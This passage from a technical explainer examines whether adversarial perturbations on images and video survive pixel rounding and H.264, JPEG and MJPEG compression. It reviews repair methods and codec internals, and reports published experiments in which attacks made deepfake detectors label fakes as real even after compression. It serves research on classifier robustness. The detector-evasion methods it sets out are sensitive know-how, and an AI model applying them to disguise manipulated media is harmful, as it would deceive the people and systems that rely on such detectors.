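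Boundary projection, Zhang and colleagues' own attack, shows that a whole-number perturbation can still be tiny. A typical change of 0.14 levels results if about 2% of the values move by one level and the rest stay the same.

The simplest way to help an attack survive rounding is to push it further past the decision boundary. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* did this by raising the margin setting in Carlini and Wagner's attack. At the default setting, 10% of the attacks survived rounding. At two higher settings, 99% and 100% survived, but the typical change grew from 0.31 levels to 0.62 and 0.91. Because raising the setting increases both the margin and the size of the changes, we can't tell from this experiment whether attacks failed because they were too close to the boundary or because rounding erased their changes.

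The same remedy barely helped DeepFool. Its overshoot setting controls how far the attack pushes the image past the decision boundary. Raising it from 1.02 to 2 nearly tripled the mean squared error, but success after rounding rose only from 23% to 24%. Rounding noise alone is unlikely to explain that. The experiment relied on each tool's own code to turn normalised values back into pixels, so a fault in that conversion is one possible explanation.

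### Repairing one value at a time

A better choice of which values to round up and which to round down can save an attack without making it much larger. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner briefly describe a greedy search for this purpose. It works on the grid of all images with whole pixel values:

1. Round the finished attack to the nearest whole numbers.
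2. Check whether the model still gives the wrong label.
3. If it doesn't, change a single pixel value to another whole number so that the image moves back towards the wrong label.
4. Repeat until the attack works again.

Carlini and Wagner report that the search never failed for any of their attacks, but they don't say how often they needed it or how long it took. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* later tested a version of the code on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. The search raised the success rate after rounding from 23% to 99.67% with one group of settings and from 60% to 100% with another. The mean squared error grew by less than 1% in both cases.

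The number of steps makes this search difficult, since each step repairs only one value and the search frequently computes the model's gradient. An MNIST digit has 784 values, and the 16-frame clip from the earlier examples has about 3,000 times as many. The code worked only for MNIST, so the tests did not measure the success rate or running time for photographs or video.

### Letting the gradient decide

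Bonnet and colleagues use one gradient to rank all the values at once. Their method takes the output of any attack and can round each fractional value up or down, so a change of +0.3 can become 0 or +1, and a change of −0.3 can become 0 or −1.

As before, let *g* be the margin gained when a given value rises by one level. (Bonnet and colleagues measure the margin as a difference between predicted probabilities, and write the rule with the opposite sign.) If *g* is positive, rounding up helps the attack, and if it is negative, rounding down does. Following the gradient everywhere gives the strongest attack that a straight-line approximation can offer, but it moves many values by a full level. Bonnet and colleagues therefore choose the rounding error *q* for each value by minimising

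(*u* + *q*)² − λ × *g* × *q*

where *u* is the change before rounding. The first term is the squared change that ends up in the file, and the second rewards a gain in margin. The number λ sets the exchange rate between them.

For *u* = +0.3, rounding down gives *q* = −0.3 and an objective value of 0.3λ*g*. Rounding up gives *q* = +0.7 and an objective value of 1 − 0.7λ*g*, which is lower when λ*g* is greater than 1. By the same calculation, for *u* = −0.3, rounding to −1 gives a lower value than rounding to 0 when λ*g* is below −1.

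| Change before rounding | Effect of raising the value | Nearest whole number | Gradient only | Weighted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | Helps the attack | 0 | +1 | +1 if λ*g* > 1, otherwise 0 |
| +0.3 | Hurts the attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.3 | Helps the attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.3 | Hurts the attack | 0 | −1 | −1 if λ*g* < −1, otherwise 0 |

With λ at 1,000, for example, a change of +0.3 becomes +1 if *g* is 0.002 and 0 if *g* is 0.0005. The threshold is higher for larger changes because going from +1 to +2 adds 3 to the squared change instead of 1, so +1.4 becomes +2 only when λ*g* exceeds 3.

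To find the best λ, the method sorts the values by the squared change required per unit of margin. It then uses a binary search to find the smallest λ that still gives a wrong label, testing each candidate on the real classifier, so the straight-line approximation only has to order the values sensibly. If even the gradient-only version fails, the method treats the image as unrecoverable.

On ResNet-18, the repaired gradient sign attack did at least as well as the unrounded version, and at a typical change of 0.4 levels its success rate was 10 percentage points higher. The repair can improve on the original attack because it computes a new gradient at the attacked image and can cancel changes that no longer help. The stronger attacks, once repaired, did slightly worse than they had in memory but far better than after ordinary rounding.

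Against the ordinary ResNet-50, repairing the sample PNG files increased the typical changes from 0.23–0.33 levels to 0.32–0.51, and all four files then worked. Against the adversarially trained network, the repair made every perturbation slightly smaller, reducing 7.16 levels to 6.91 and 12.06 to 11.82, and again all four files worked. The files that had failed already had enough distortion, but ordinary rounding had put some of it in directions that didn't help.

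The extra computation is modest. An ImageNet photograph needs one gradient, which takes about as much computation as two runs of the classifier, and at most 18 further runs. The 16-frame clip would need only about three or four more runs than a photograph, because the binary search halves the list each time, although each run on a video model takes longer.

### Do More Steps

Zhu and colleagues' method, Do More Steps (DMS), has two parts. The first part, which is close to the gradient-only rule in the table, computes the gradient of the loss at the attacked image, then rounds each fractional value up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. A change of +0.3 becomes +1 or 0, and −0.3 becomes 0 or −1.

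The second part runs only if the first fails. It makes a copy of the image with every value one level higher and averages gradients at several points on the straight line between the two images. This technique, called integrated gradients, estimates how much each value contributes to the model's output along that line. The method adds one level to the 20% of values with the best scores. It then repeats the procedure with a copy one level lower and subtracts one level from the best 20%.

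For Carlini and Wagner's attack on ImageNet, nearest rounding kept 25% to 34% of the images adversarial. The first part of the method alone kept 93% to 97%, depending on the network, and both parts together kept 95% to 98%. For the other six attacks, the full method kept at least 99.4%.

The first part requires one gradient computation, and the second requires several more for each of its two passes. The second part can add a lot of distortion. If the two groups of values don't overlap, it moves 40% of the image by one level, which alone produces a root-mean-square change of 0.63 levels. As printed, the algorithm clips the result to the range 0 to 255 but not to ε, so a value already at the ε limit can end up beyond it.

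### Rounding while the attack is still running

These repairs are applied after the attack finishes. If the attack instead rounds after every step, later steps can correct the errors from earlier rounding. Zhang and colleagues tested this with boundary projection on ImageNet, using 100 steps. The typical change was about 0.70 levels when the attack rounded once at the end and 0.16 when it rounded after each step. It fell to 0.14 when the attack also adjusted its step lengths to allow for rounding. All three versions had a 100% success rate.

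The kind of rounding still matters. DDN normally rounds to the nearest whole number after each step, and in tests by Bonnet and colleagues it did worse than two attacks that they repaired at the end. DDN improved when they removed its rounding and repaired the result once, and it improved further when they used gradient-guided rounding at every step. This needed no extra gradients because DDN already computes one at each step.

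### Without access to the gradient

The greedy search, the weighted rule and DMS all need the model's gradient. An attacker who can't see inside the target can compute the gradient on another model and hope the result transfers. Zhu and colleagues tested this with 12 attacks and four source models, and DMS raised the success rate on the other models by only about one percentage point on average. One likely reason is that an attack tuned on one model doesn't stop exactly at another's boundary, so fewer images are close enough for rounding to decide the outcome.

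Attacks that estimate gradients by querying the target can still work when every step has to be a whole level, but they need many more queries. In *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, this restriction raised the success of NES-PGD after rounding from 47% to 73% at an ε of 10 levels. It also raised the average number of queries from about 16,000 to 215,000 and lowered success in memory from 100% to 74%.

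The same paper describes a search that uses no gradients and considers only whole-number perturbations. The method samples some of these, queries the classifier for label probabilities, and narrows the search around the most promising ones. With the same ε, it fooled Inception-v3 on 99% of the photographs when any wrong label counted, using about 4,700 queries on average, and on 96% when a specific wrong label was required, using about 12,700. Rounding removed none of these successes because every image tested already had whole pixel values.

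## What does a lossy video codec do to a small perturbation?

Saving frames as video usually adds a colour conversion and lossy compression to the rounding described so far. H.264 is an International Telecommunication Union standard titled *Advanced video coding for generic audiovisual services*. Its first edition dates from May 2003, and the edition now in force dates from June 2026.

Vcodex's *H.264/AVC 4x4 Transform and Quantization*, a technical paper from a video-coding consultancy, explains that the standard requires every decoder to use the same steps to turn a file back into frames, but lets programmers design the encoding steps as they like. Two encoders can therefore remove different parts of the same perturbation. The settings below are those of x264, a free H.264 encoder that many people run through the video program FFmpeg.

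### Colour conversion

The earlier four-pixel example used luma values from 0 to 255. Most video uses a narrower range. Pegasys, a maker of encoding software, describes 16 to 235 as the normal setting. The conversion then becomes

luma = 16 + (219/255) × (0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue)

Raising all three colours by one level raises luma by only 0.86. Raising green alone adds 0.50, red alone 0.26 and blue alone 0.10. The software then rounds luma to a whole number. Because 256 shades of grey map to only 220 luma values, about one in seven of the one-level steps between greys disappears. For example, greys 102 and 103 both become 104.

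In a textured area, the fractional parts of the unrounded luma values act as dithering, as do the fractions left by resizing. In a flat area, a uniform change alters either every pixel or none.

Four pixels usually share one pair of chroma values, a format called 4:2:0. According to FFmpeg's *H.264 Video Encoding Guide*, QuickTime and most other players accept only this format for H.264. The Academy Software Foundation, which supports open-source film production software, gives an example command for turning PNG frames into H.264 video. The command narrows the range and halves the chroma resolution before compression starts.

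Chroma subsampling removes half of a perturbation that moves every colour value up or down at random. The share that remains is calculated by multiplying each change after conversion by the original change in the same place, adding up the products, and dividing by the total for the unconverted perturbation. Luma carries a third of the pattern and keeps all of it, apart from rounding. Chroma carries the other two thirds, and averaging the unrelated changes in four pixels keeps a quarter of that, or a sixth of the whole, which brings the total kept to a half. This assumes the software averages the four pixels and later copies the result back to each of them.

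### Prediction

The encoder next divides each frame into macroblocks, squares of 16 by 16 pixels. It predicts each one from pixels that the decoder will already have. An intra prediction extends neighbouring pixels of the same frame, while an inter prediction copies an area from another frame, shifted to follow any motion. The encoder subtracts the prediction and compresses only the difference, called the residual.

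Subtracting the prediction loses no information, because the decoder adds the same prediction back, but it affects how much of the perturbation later steps remove. In a still background, the previous frame predicts the clean picture almost perfectly, so the residual contains little except the perturbation. The encoder may then skip the macroblock and send no residual. The decoder instead copies that block from the previous frame, along with whatever remains of that frame's perturbation.

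According to the manual page for Ubuntu's *x264* package, the encoder by default checks for such macroblocks early and places I-frames, which use only intra prediction, at most 250 frames apart. A 16-frame clip without a scene cut will therefore usually contain one I-frame, at the start, and the other 15 frames will depend on it directly or indirectly.

### From pixels to coefficients

The encoder cuts the residual into small blocks, typically 4 by 4 values, and describes each block as a mixture of 16 fixed patterns. One pattern is uniform brightness, and the others are progressively finer waves running across the block, down it, or both. The amount of each pattern is called its coefficient. H.264 computes the coefficients with a close relative of the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG uses.

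The transform doesn't discard anything either. *Low-Complexity Transform and Quantization in H.264/AVC*, by Malvar, Hallapuro and colleagues, explains that whole-number arithmetic can compute it exactly, so small differences in calculation don't build up between the encoder and decoder.

With the usual scaling, the squares of the 16 coefficients have the same sum as the squares of the 16 residual values. So if no luma value in a block changes by more than *d*, no coefficient can change by more than 4*d*. A coefficient reaches that limit when every pixel changes by *d* and all the changes push the coefficient in the same direction. Unrelated changes mostly cancel, so a typical coefficient is only as large as a typical pixel change.

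### Dividing by the quantisation step

The main loss comes when the encoder divides each coefficient by the quantisation step and rounds the result to a whole number. Richardson (2003), in *H.264 / MPEG-4 Part 10 White Paper*, gives the step for each value of the quantisation parameter, a setting from 0 to 51. The step doubles whenever the parameter rises by 6:

step(parameter + 6) = 2 × step(parameter)

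At parameter 5 the step is 1.125, so it is 2.25 at 11, 4.5 at 17 and 9 at 23. The later Vcodex paper uses 1.114 at parameter 5, which gives 8.9 at 23. Chroma uses the same parameter as luma up to 30 and a lower one beyond that, unless someone sets an offset.

Ordinary rounding would turn every coefficient smaller than half a step into zero. Encoders usually zero out a wider range, because zeros take up little space. The reference software that Richardson describes adds a third of a step to the size of an intra coefficient, or a sixth to that of an inter coefficient, and then rounds down to a whole number of steps. An intra coefficient therefore becomes zero if it is smaller than two thirds of a step, and an inter coefficient if it is smaller than five sixths.

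| Quantisation parameter | Step | Intra coefficients dropped below | Inter coefficients dropped below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.125 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 11 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 17 | 4.5 | 3 | 3.75 |
| 23 | 9 | 6 | 7.5 |
| 29 | 18 | 12 | 15 |
| 35 | 36 | 24 | 30 |

The default settings of x264 are almost the same. Its manual page lists dead zones of 11 for intra blocks and 21 for inter blocks. The encoder subtracts these numbers from 32 in *set.c* (Merritt, 2005), the source file that prepares quantisation. Dividing the result by 64 gives the fraction of a step that is added before rounding down, which is 0.33 for intra and 0.17 for inter. At parameter 23, the thresholds are 6.05 and 7.45.

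In the four-pixel example, colour conversion turned an alternating change in red into an increase of one luma value in two of the four pixels. If this pattern fills a 4-by-4 block, the squared changes add up to 8, so no coefficient can be larger than √8, or about 2.8. When the clean picture is perfectly predictable, encoding at parameter 23 erases the pattern completely.

Inter coefficients from 7.5 up to 16.5 all become 9, which is one step, so a coefficient of 8 grows slightly and one of 16 shrinks by almost half. Rounding pixel values had the same mixed effect on a smaller scale.

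### Decoding

The decoder multiplies each stored number by the step, reverses the transform, rounds, and adds the prediction. Coefficients that the encoder set to zero stay at zero. Richardson works through one block at parameter 10, where the step is only 2. Eight of the block's 16 residual values change, seven by 1 and one by 2. Even at this setting, which is far finer than usual, the codec's errors can be as large as a perturbation of one or two levels.

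H.264 also has a filter that smooths the edges between blocks, and x264 switches it on by default. It can blur a perturbation near those edges, and the blurring carries over to later frames, which copy from the filtered frame. Finally, the player or loading software spreads each pair of chroma values over four pixels again and converts the frame to red, green and blue. The conversion expands the luma range, so a change of one luma level becomes a change of 1.16 pixel levels, and the results are rounded again.

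### An illustration with random changes

The following illustrative calculation assumes that the prediction matches the clean block exactly and that a perturbation moves each colour value of each pixel up or down by the same amount, with each direction chosen at random. A sign perturbation would look like this if its signs had no pattern.

With independent changes of ±ε in red, green and blue, luma has a standard deviation of

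(219/255) × √(0.299² + 0.587² + 0.114²) × ε ≈ 0.574 × ε

The transform gives every coefficient the same standard deviation. Each coefficient sums contributions from 48 colour values, so its distribution is approximately normal. The table uses parameter 23 and leaves out the small effect of rounding luma to whole numbers. The last two columns apply the earlier 4:2:0 measure to the inter block.

| Change in each colour value | Standard deviation of luma coefficients | Kept in an inter block | Kept in an intra block | Luma pattern that remains | Full colour pattern that remains |
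|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±2 levels | 1.1 | almost none | almost none | almost none | almost none |
| ±8 levels | 4.6 | 10% | 19% | 41% | 14% |
| ±16 levels | 9.2 | 41% | 51% | 73% | 31% |

A perturbation of ±2 levels changes luma by at most 1.72, so no coefficient can exceed 6.9 even if all 48 changes reinforce one another. This is below the inter threshold of 7.5.

At ±8 levels, the encoder keeps the largest 10% of the luma coefficients, which hold about 40% of the luma pattern. Much less of the full colour pattern remains, because averaging over four pixels has already halved the typical chroma change, so only about 0.1% of chroma coefficients pass the threshold. At ±16 levels, roughly 10% of them do.

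The percentages depend on the luma formula. High-definition video commonly gives green a weight of 0.715 instead of 0.587. With the higher weight, the standard deviation at ±8 levels rises from 4.6 to 5.2, and the share of inter-block coefficients that survive rises from 10% to about 15%.

### The same size, arranged differently

A uniform brightness offset survives much better than random changes of the same size. Raising red, green and blue by 8 levels throughout the block raises luma by 6.87 everywhere. The wave patterns have equal positive and negative parts, so their coefficients stay at zero. The entire change goes into the coefficient for uniform brightness, which reaches 4 × 6.87, or about 27.5. The encoder stores this as three steps, or 27, and the decoder returns an offset of 7.9 levels.

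An offset of 2 levels produces a coefficient of 6.9. An inter block rounds this to zero, which removes the offset, but an intra block rounds it up to 9, and the offset comes back as 2.6 levels.

A uniform offset produces an even larger coefficient in a larger block. In H.264's transform for 8 by 8 pixel blocks, the coefficient is eight times as large as the change in each pixel. Richardson also describes a mode for 16 by 16 intra macroblocks that transforms the brightness coefficients of the 16 small blocks a second time, which raises the factor to 16. The coefficients produced by random changes keep the same typical size in larger blocks.

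Real perturbations lie between these extremes. Smooth shading or a broad stripe isn't uniform, but it puts most of its energy into a few coefficients, which helps it survive. Moving red, green and blue in the same direction within each pixel also helps. If the colours move together but the direction varies at random from pixel to pixel, ±8 levels give luma coefficients a standard deviation of 6.9. About a quarter of them then pass the inter threshold, compared with a tenth when the colours vary independently.

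A uniform offset changes little except brightness, though, and a model may tolerate that easily. We can't infer which patterns fool a classifier from the fact that the codec preserves smooth ones better.

### Fixed and changing perturbations

Prediction between frames makes a similar difference over time, for example in a still scene with the same perturbation in every frame. x264 uses a finer quantization step for I-frames than for the frames that follow. By default, the later frames' step is 1.40 times the I-frame's, so if they use a step of 9, the I-frame uses about 6.4, and its intra threshold is about 4.3.

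In the random example with ±8 levels, 35% of the luma coefficients pass that threshold, and later frames copy them from the I-frame. The copy differs from the intended perturbation by at most 4.3 in any coefficient, which is below the inter threshold of 7.5, so the encoder sends no correction. Each later frame therefore keeps the 35% from the I-frame instead of the 10% it would have kept without a perturbed frame to copy.

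If the perturbation changes in every frame, each new residual contains both the new pattern and the removal of the old one. The encoder sends an approximate correction where the difference passes the threshold and leaves the old pattern in place elsewhere. The decoded frame then mixes parts of several perturbations, each computed for a different frame.

Motion weakens the advantage of a fixed perturbation. When the camera pans, the encoder shifts the copied area to follow the scene, which also shifts the perturbation in it. A pattern fixed to the pixel grid then ends up in the wrong place, and the encoder has to correct it. A uniform offset looks the same after a shift, and if only its strength varies from frame to frame, x264 can sometimes handle the change through weighted prediction, which brightens or darkens the copied frame as a whole.

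Fixed patterns may also benefit from how x264 distributes its bits. Merritt (2009), in *A qualitative overview of x264's ratecontrol methods*, points out that an error in a scene with little motion can remain visible for several seconds. Bits therefore improve quality more in such scenes than elsewhere, and a perturbation benefits too if it is in an area that later frames will copy.

### Constant rate factor and constant parameter

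Many people who save a video with x264 set a constant rate factor (CRF) instead of a quantisation parameter, or leave the CRF at its default of 23. CRF runs from 0 to 51, like the quantisation parameter, and adding 6 roughly halves the file size, according to FFmpeg. slhck.info's *CRF Guide (Constant Rate Factor in x264, x265 and libvpx)* (2017) recommends values between 18 and 28 for x264 and gives a default of 28 for x265, which encodes the newer H.265 format.

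The two settings still differ. CRF sets a quality target, and the encoder chooses a parameter for each frame to meet it. Merritt explains that viewers notice less detail in complex or fast-moving scenes, so the encoder can use a higher parameter there. By default, x264 also varies the parameter within a frame, according to how much detail each area contains. A nearly fixed step requires a constant parameter, and even then the ratio of 1.40 gives I-frames a finer step.

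Changing the quantization parameter by a few units greatly affects how much of a small perturbation survives. In the random example with ±8 levels, an inter block keeps 24% of the luma coefficients at a parameter of 20, 10% at 23 and 2% at 26. A clip saved at CRF 23 may contain blocks with parameters above and below 23, so the CRF setting doesn't determine how much of an attack survives.

The perturbation can itself lead the encoder to use a coarser step in a flat area, because random changes make the area look more detailed. These changes also take many bits to store. If the user has set a maximum bitrate and the video would exceed it, the encoder compresses more strongly, according to FFmpeg. The stronger compression removes more of the perturbation's coefficients.

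### Why real blocks differ from the illustration

The illustration assumed a perfect prediction, which is reasonable for a still background but not for moving leaves or a face turning towards the camera. In those regions, the clean residual already has nonzero coefficients, and the perturbation is added to them. Suppose a clean inter coefficient is 7.3, just below the threshold at parameter 23. A perturbation that adds 0.4 moves it to 7.7, and the encoder stores 9 instead of 0. Elsewhere, a perturbation may raise a coefficient from 9 to 13 without effect, because the encoder stores both as 9.

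Texture therefore acts as dithering again. If the clean coefficients are spread widely compared with the step, most small changes have no effect and a few cause a jump of 9. On average, these jumps can preserve much of the original pattern, even when each change is far below the threshold. Rounding also adds noise, with a typical error of 9/√12, or about 2.6 luma values, compared with 0.29 levels for whole-number pixels.

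In the earlier margin calculation, a one-level attack had a gain of about 4,300 times the noise, so noise nine times as large would still rarely defeat a sign perturbation. The more serious loss occurs in flat and well-predicted areas, where the codec removes the perturbation and its errors therefore point in the opposite direction. The proportion of texture to flat background in a clip may therefore matter as much as the average error.

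By default, x264 uses trellis quantisation in its final pass rather than a simple threshold. This method weighs the error from changing a coefficient against the bits saved, so a coefficient above the threshold may still be removed. Another default setting removes small isolated coefficients from frames that the encoder predicts from earlier ones. The "grain" setting, intended for film grain, turns this removal off and narrows both dead zones to 6. An encoder processes film grain and a random perturbation in much the same way, so the setting probably preserves more of both.

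Attack perturbations follow the gradient of a particular model, unlike random noise, and that model may respond mainly to edges, textures or moving objects. We can calculate how much of a pattern survives, but only experiments on compressed attacks can show whether what survives still fools the model.

### Lossless video

A lossless codec doesn't divide by a quantisation step. FFV1, from the FFmpeg project, predicts each value from its neighbours in the same frame and stores the exact difference. H.264 also has a lossless mode, which bypasses the transform and the quantisation. In 8-bit x264, a quantisation parameter of 0 selects this mode, and only the high444 profile supports it. According to FFmpeg, the files are likely to be huge, and most players not based on FFmpeg can't open them.

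CRF values of 17 or 18 are lossy, but FFmpeg describes them as visually lossless or nearly so, meaning that the result looks the same as the source to a viewer. At a quantization parameter of 18, the quantization step is 5, and the encoder drops every luma coefficient below about 4.2 in an inter block. Such a setting can easily remove a perturbation designed to escape a viewer's notice.

According to FFmpeg's guide, lossless files may not look lossless if the source frames are in red, green and blue, because converting them to luma and chroma changes the colours. A variant of the encoder, libx264rgb, keeps the original colours. FFV1 can also store red, green and blue, using a colour transform that it can reverse exactly.

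Converting RGB to luma and chroma introduces error even at full chroma resolution. With 8-bit values in the narrower range, rounding luma and chroma leads to typical errors of about 0.6 levels in red, 0.4 in green and 0.7 in blue after conversion back, before the final rounding. These are about twice the error from rounding pixel values directly. Halving the chroma resolution adds the much larger loss described earlier, and x264 produces 4:2:0 output unless the user chooses another format. An attacker who selects lossless H.264 can therefore lose half of a random colour pattern without any warning.

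### Why the file extension doesn't settle it

A file extension such as .avi, .mkv or .mp4 indicates the container, which packages video, sound and timing information in one file. The codec determines how the video is compressed. FFmpeg's guide uses the name output.mkv for both lossy and lossless examples, and an AVI file can hold uncompressed frames, FFV1 or a lossy format.

x264 can choose a container from the file name, but the video inside is always H.264, and the compression settings are separate. Renaming a file changes neither the container nor the codec. Copying the compressed video from an MP4 file into an MKV file leaves the decoded pixel values unchanged, but transcoding it can change them even if the new file has the same extension.

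A program that inspects video files can report the codec, profile and chroma format, but these may not be enough to tell whether the frames have been through lossy compression. The high444 profile allows both lossy and lossless compression, and an FFV1 file may contain frames that someone previously saved with a lossy codec, in which case it preserves the damage.

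## Do adversarial videos still work after compression?

Compression defeats some adversarial videos but not others. Attacks designed without compression in mind usually lose some of their effectiveness, and sometimes most of it, while attacks designed to survive it can stay nearly as effective. Published results vary widely because the experiments used different codecs, models and perturbation sizes. Some experiments also lack a control measuring how often the model errs on compressed, unattacked clips.

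### How researchers measure the loss

The destruction rate is the share of successful adversarial inputs that stop working after a transformation. Kurakin and colleagues introduced it in their 2016 work on printed adversarial images. Let C be 1 when the classifier gives an image its correct label and 0 when it doesn't. Summing over all the images in a test,

destruction rate = sum of [C(original) × (1 − C(attacked)) × C(attacked, then transformed)] ÷ sum of [C(original) × (1 − C(attacked))]

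The second sum counts the images that the classifier labeled correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. The first sum counts how many of those the classifier labeled correctly again after the transformation. Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 photographs correctly, an attack fools it on 60 of those 80, and compression restores the correct label on 15 of those 60. The destruction rate is then 15/60, or 25%.

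The formula doesn't account for which wrong label the classifier gives. If a targeted attack makes the classifier label a cat as a toaster, and compression changes that label to dog, the attacker has failed, but the attack still counts as having survived. Errors that compression causes by itself also count in the attack's favour, so a classifier that mistakes heavily compressed cats for dogs, whether or not they were attacked, will produce a low destruction rate.

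The table shows results from Kurakin and colleagues, who printed adversarial images, photographed the prints with a phone and gave the cropped photos to the classifier Inception v3. Each figure is based on about 100 images, with an ε of 16 levels.

| Attack | Correct labels before printing | Correct labels on the photos | Destruction rate, random images | Destruction rate, confident attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
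| Single gradient sign step | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| Basic iterative method | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Iterative, towards the least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |

Accuracy under the single-step attack hardly changed, although the classifier got one in eight of the fooled images right once they were photographed. Photographing must therefore have caused errors on other images, as it did on clean pictures, where accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.8%.

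The attack that targeted the least likely label was the most effective on the image files but the least effective once the images were printed and photographed. The classifier was right on only 1% of the files, but on 60% of the photos.

The last column covers attacks where the classifier gave its wrong label a probability of at least 80%. High confidence apparently helped the single-step attack survive, but for the iterative attacks the destruction rate was higher. Kurakin and colleagues suspect that the iterative attacks reach high confidence through subtle combinations of pixel changes that a camera doesn't preserve. High confidence protects an attack against errors unrelated to the perturbation, but protects it much less when the transformation removes the pattern that produced the confidence.

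In a second experiment, Kurakin and colleagues transformed 1,000 ImageNet photographs in software, again with an ε of 16. Changes in brightness and contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the single-step and basic iterative attacks, and fewer than 20% of those aimed at the least likely label. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed more, up to 80% to 90% of iterative attacks. No transformation destroyed every attack, and the single-step attack was the most robust.

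The size of the changes probably explains some of that difference. A single gradient sign step changes almost every pixel value by the full 16 levels, while an iterative attack can leave many values short of that limit, so the iterative attacks tended to make smaller changes at the same ε.

### JPEG against small and large perturbations

Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, varied the size of the perturbation and kept the JPEG quality fixed at 75. They perturbed the ImageNet validation photographs with one gradient sign step to attack OverFeat, an early image classifier, then compressed the results. OverFeat labelled 58% of the clean photographs correctly.

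| ε | Accuracy after the attack | Accuracy after the attack and JPEG | Share of the lost accuracy that came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 23% | 48% | 71% |
| 5/255 | 11% | 26% | 32% |
| 10/255 | 9% | 17% | 16% |

JPEG repaired most of the damage from the smallest perturbation but little of the damage from the largest. It may have removed more of the attack than the last column shows, because compression also lowered the average probability that OverFeat gave to its original label for clean photographs.

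These sizes may not be measured in pixel levels, because the procedure standardises each photograph, by shifting and scaling its values, before adding the perturbation. If ε refers to the standardised values, a perturbation of 1/255 would be only a fraction of a pixel level, as in the earlier example with normalised inputs.

Dziugaite and colleagues also tested whether any noise of the same strength would have improved accuracy. They took the change that JPEG had made to each attacked photograph, shuffled its values into random positions and added the result to the attacked photograph. At the smallest ε, accuracy on the attacked photographs was 23%. JPEG compression raised it to 48%, while adding the shuffled change lowered it to 7%.

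So the repair depended on where JPEG made its changes and in which direction. This fits the earlier arithmetic, which showed that a codec weakens an attack most when its errors point in the opposite direction to the perturbation. The control is imperfect because shuffling also turns errors that follow the picture into fine random noise, which a classifier may handle worse. Dziugaite and colleagues suggested that a perturbation moves a photograph away from the images that JPEG can produce and that compression moves it back, but they left the explanation open.

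### An ordinary attack on video

In *Adversarial Deepfakes* (2020), Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues saved attacked videos in three formats, then tested them again on deepfake detectors, which are classifiers that judge whether someone has manipulated a face in a video. Two of the detectors, XceptionNet and MesoNet, judge each frame separately, and an attack succeeded on a frame if the detector labelled a fake face as real.

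Hussain and colleagues' attack started from the original frame and took steps of one level, with an ε of 16 levels, so pixel values stayed whole numbers. When they stored the frames without compression, the attack succeeded on 99.85% of frames against XceptionNet and 98.15% against MesoNet. When they saved the same videos as MJPEG, which compresses every frame as a separate JPEG image, success fell to 58.46% against XceptionNet, but only to 92.72% against MesoNet.

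The attack changed pixels by far less than its limit of ε = 16 because it stopped as soon as the detector changed its classification. The largest change in a frame averaged about 1.0 level on XceptionNet and 1.8 levels on MesoNet. The attack on XceptionNet thus combined a tiny perturbation with an early stop, the two conditions that also made attacks fragile under rounding.

The results varied widely across the four methods used to make the fakes. After MJPEG compression, XceptionNet classified as real about 43% of the attacked frames made with two face-swapping methods and 95% of those made with NeuralTextures, although the average perturbation was the same size. XceptionNet was also least accurate on NeuralTextures fakes before any attack, at 92% compared with 97% or 98% for the others. It may have classified these frames as fake by a smaller margin, so that one step of the attack moved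 them further past the decision boundary, or compression alone may have hidden the signs of manipulation. Testing unattacked fakes after the same compression would separate the two explanations, but the detectors' reported accuracy comes from a lightly compressed test set that had not gone through MJPEG compression.

All of these figures are for individual frames. If a detector judged a whole video by the majority of its frames, the attacker's success would depend on how the surviving frames were distributed among the videos. 58% could be enough for the attacker in some videos, and 43% could be too little in others.

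### Optimising over random transformations

An attacker who expects compression can look for a perturbation that works on many altered copies of a frame. At each step, the attack transforms the current frame in several random ways, measures the loss on every copy, and follows the gradient of the average:

average loss = (1/*n*) × [loss(*t*₁(*x*)) + loss(*t*₂(*x*)) + … + loss(*t*ₙ(*x*))]

Here *x* is the attacked frame and each *t* is a randomly chosen transformation. Hussain and colleagues used blurring, added noise, small shifts, and shrinking followed by enlarging, with 12 copies per step.

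Blurring and shrinking remove fine detail, much as a codec does, and they have usable gradients. Including H.264 directly would be awkward because its rounding gives a gradient of zero almost everywhere. A tiny change in a coefficient usually has no effect, but occasionally it causes a jump. A perturbation that still works on the blurred copies has to rely on coarser patterns, which have a better chance of surviving compression.

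With this method, success after MJPEG compression rose to about 98% on XceptionNet and more than 99% on MesoNet, but the mean perturbation also grew, to 3.3 and 6.4 levels respectively. Hussain and colleagues compared the two attacks at the same perturbation size, about 2 levels, to find out how much the averaging contributed. The success rates on uncompressed video match those for XceptionNet, so this comparison probably used that detector.

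| Attack | Average largest change, in levels | Success after MJPEG |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0 | 58.5% |
| Ordinary, larger | 2.0 | 74.7% |
| Averaged over transformations | 2.0 | 85.0% |
| Averaged over transformations, larger | 3.3 | 98.2% |

Much of the improvement came from larger perturbations. Doubling the ordinary perturbation added 16 percentage points. Averaging added 10 more at the same size, and the remaining 13 came with a further increase in size.

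Even a large perturbation may not survive compression, however. Hussain and colleagues also attacked a detector that reads seven consecutive frames together. Some attacks used the detector's gradient, and others had to estimate it by querying the detector.

| Attack on the seven-frame detector | Average largest change, in levels | Success, uncompressed | Success after MJPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| With gradients, ordinary | 9.4 | 100% | 77.7% |
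| With gradients, averaged | 15.0 | 100% | 100% |
| With queries, ordinary | 15.6 | 88.0% | 24.4% |
| With queries, averaged | 15.8 | 88.2% | 51.0% |

The two query-based attacks made changes of almost the same size and did equally well without compression, so comparing them isolates the effect of averaging better than comparing the other pair. After MJPEG, the averaged query-based attack succeeded roughly twice as often as the one without averaging. It still worked only half as often as the averaged attack with gradients, which made slightly smaller changes. Estimated gradients are noisy, so much of a perturbation built from one probably contributes little to the margin.

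Averaging raised the success rate of query-based attacks after compression from 64% to 84% against XceptionNet, but the rate stayed at 78% against MesoNet. Averaging also increased the number of queries per frame from 985 to about 2,150.

### Heavy H.264 compression

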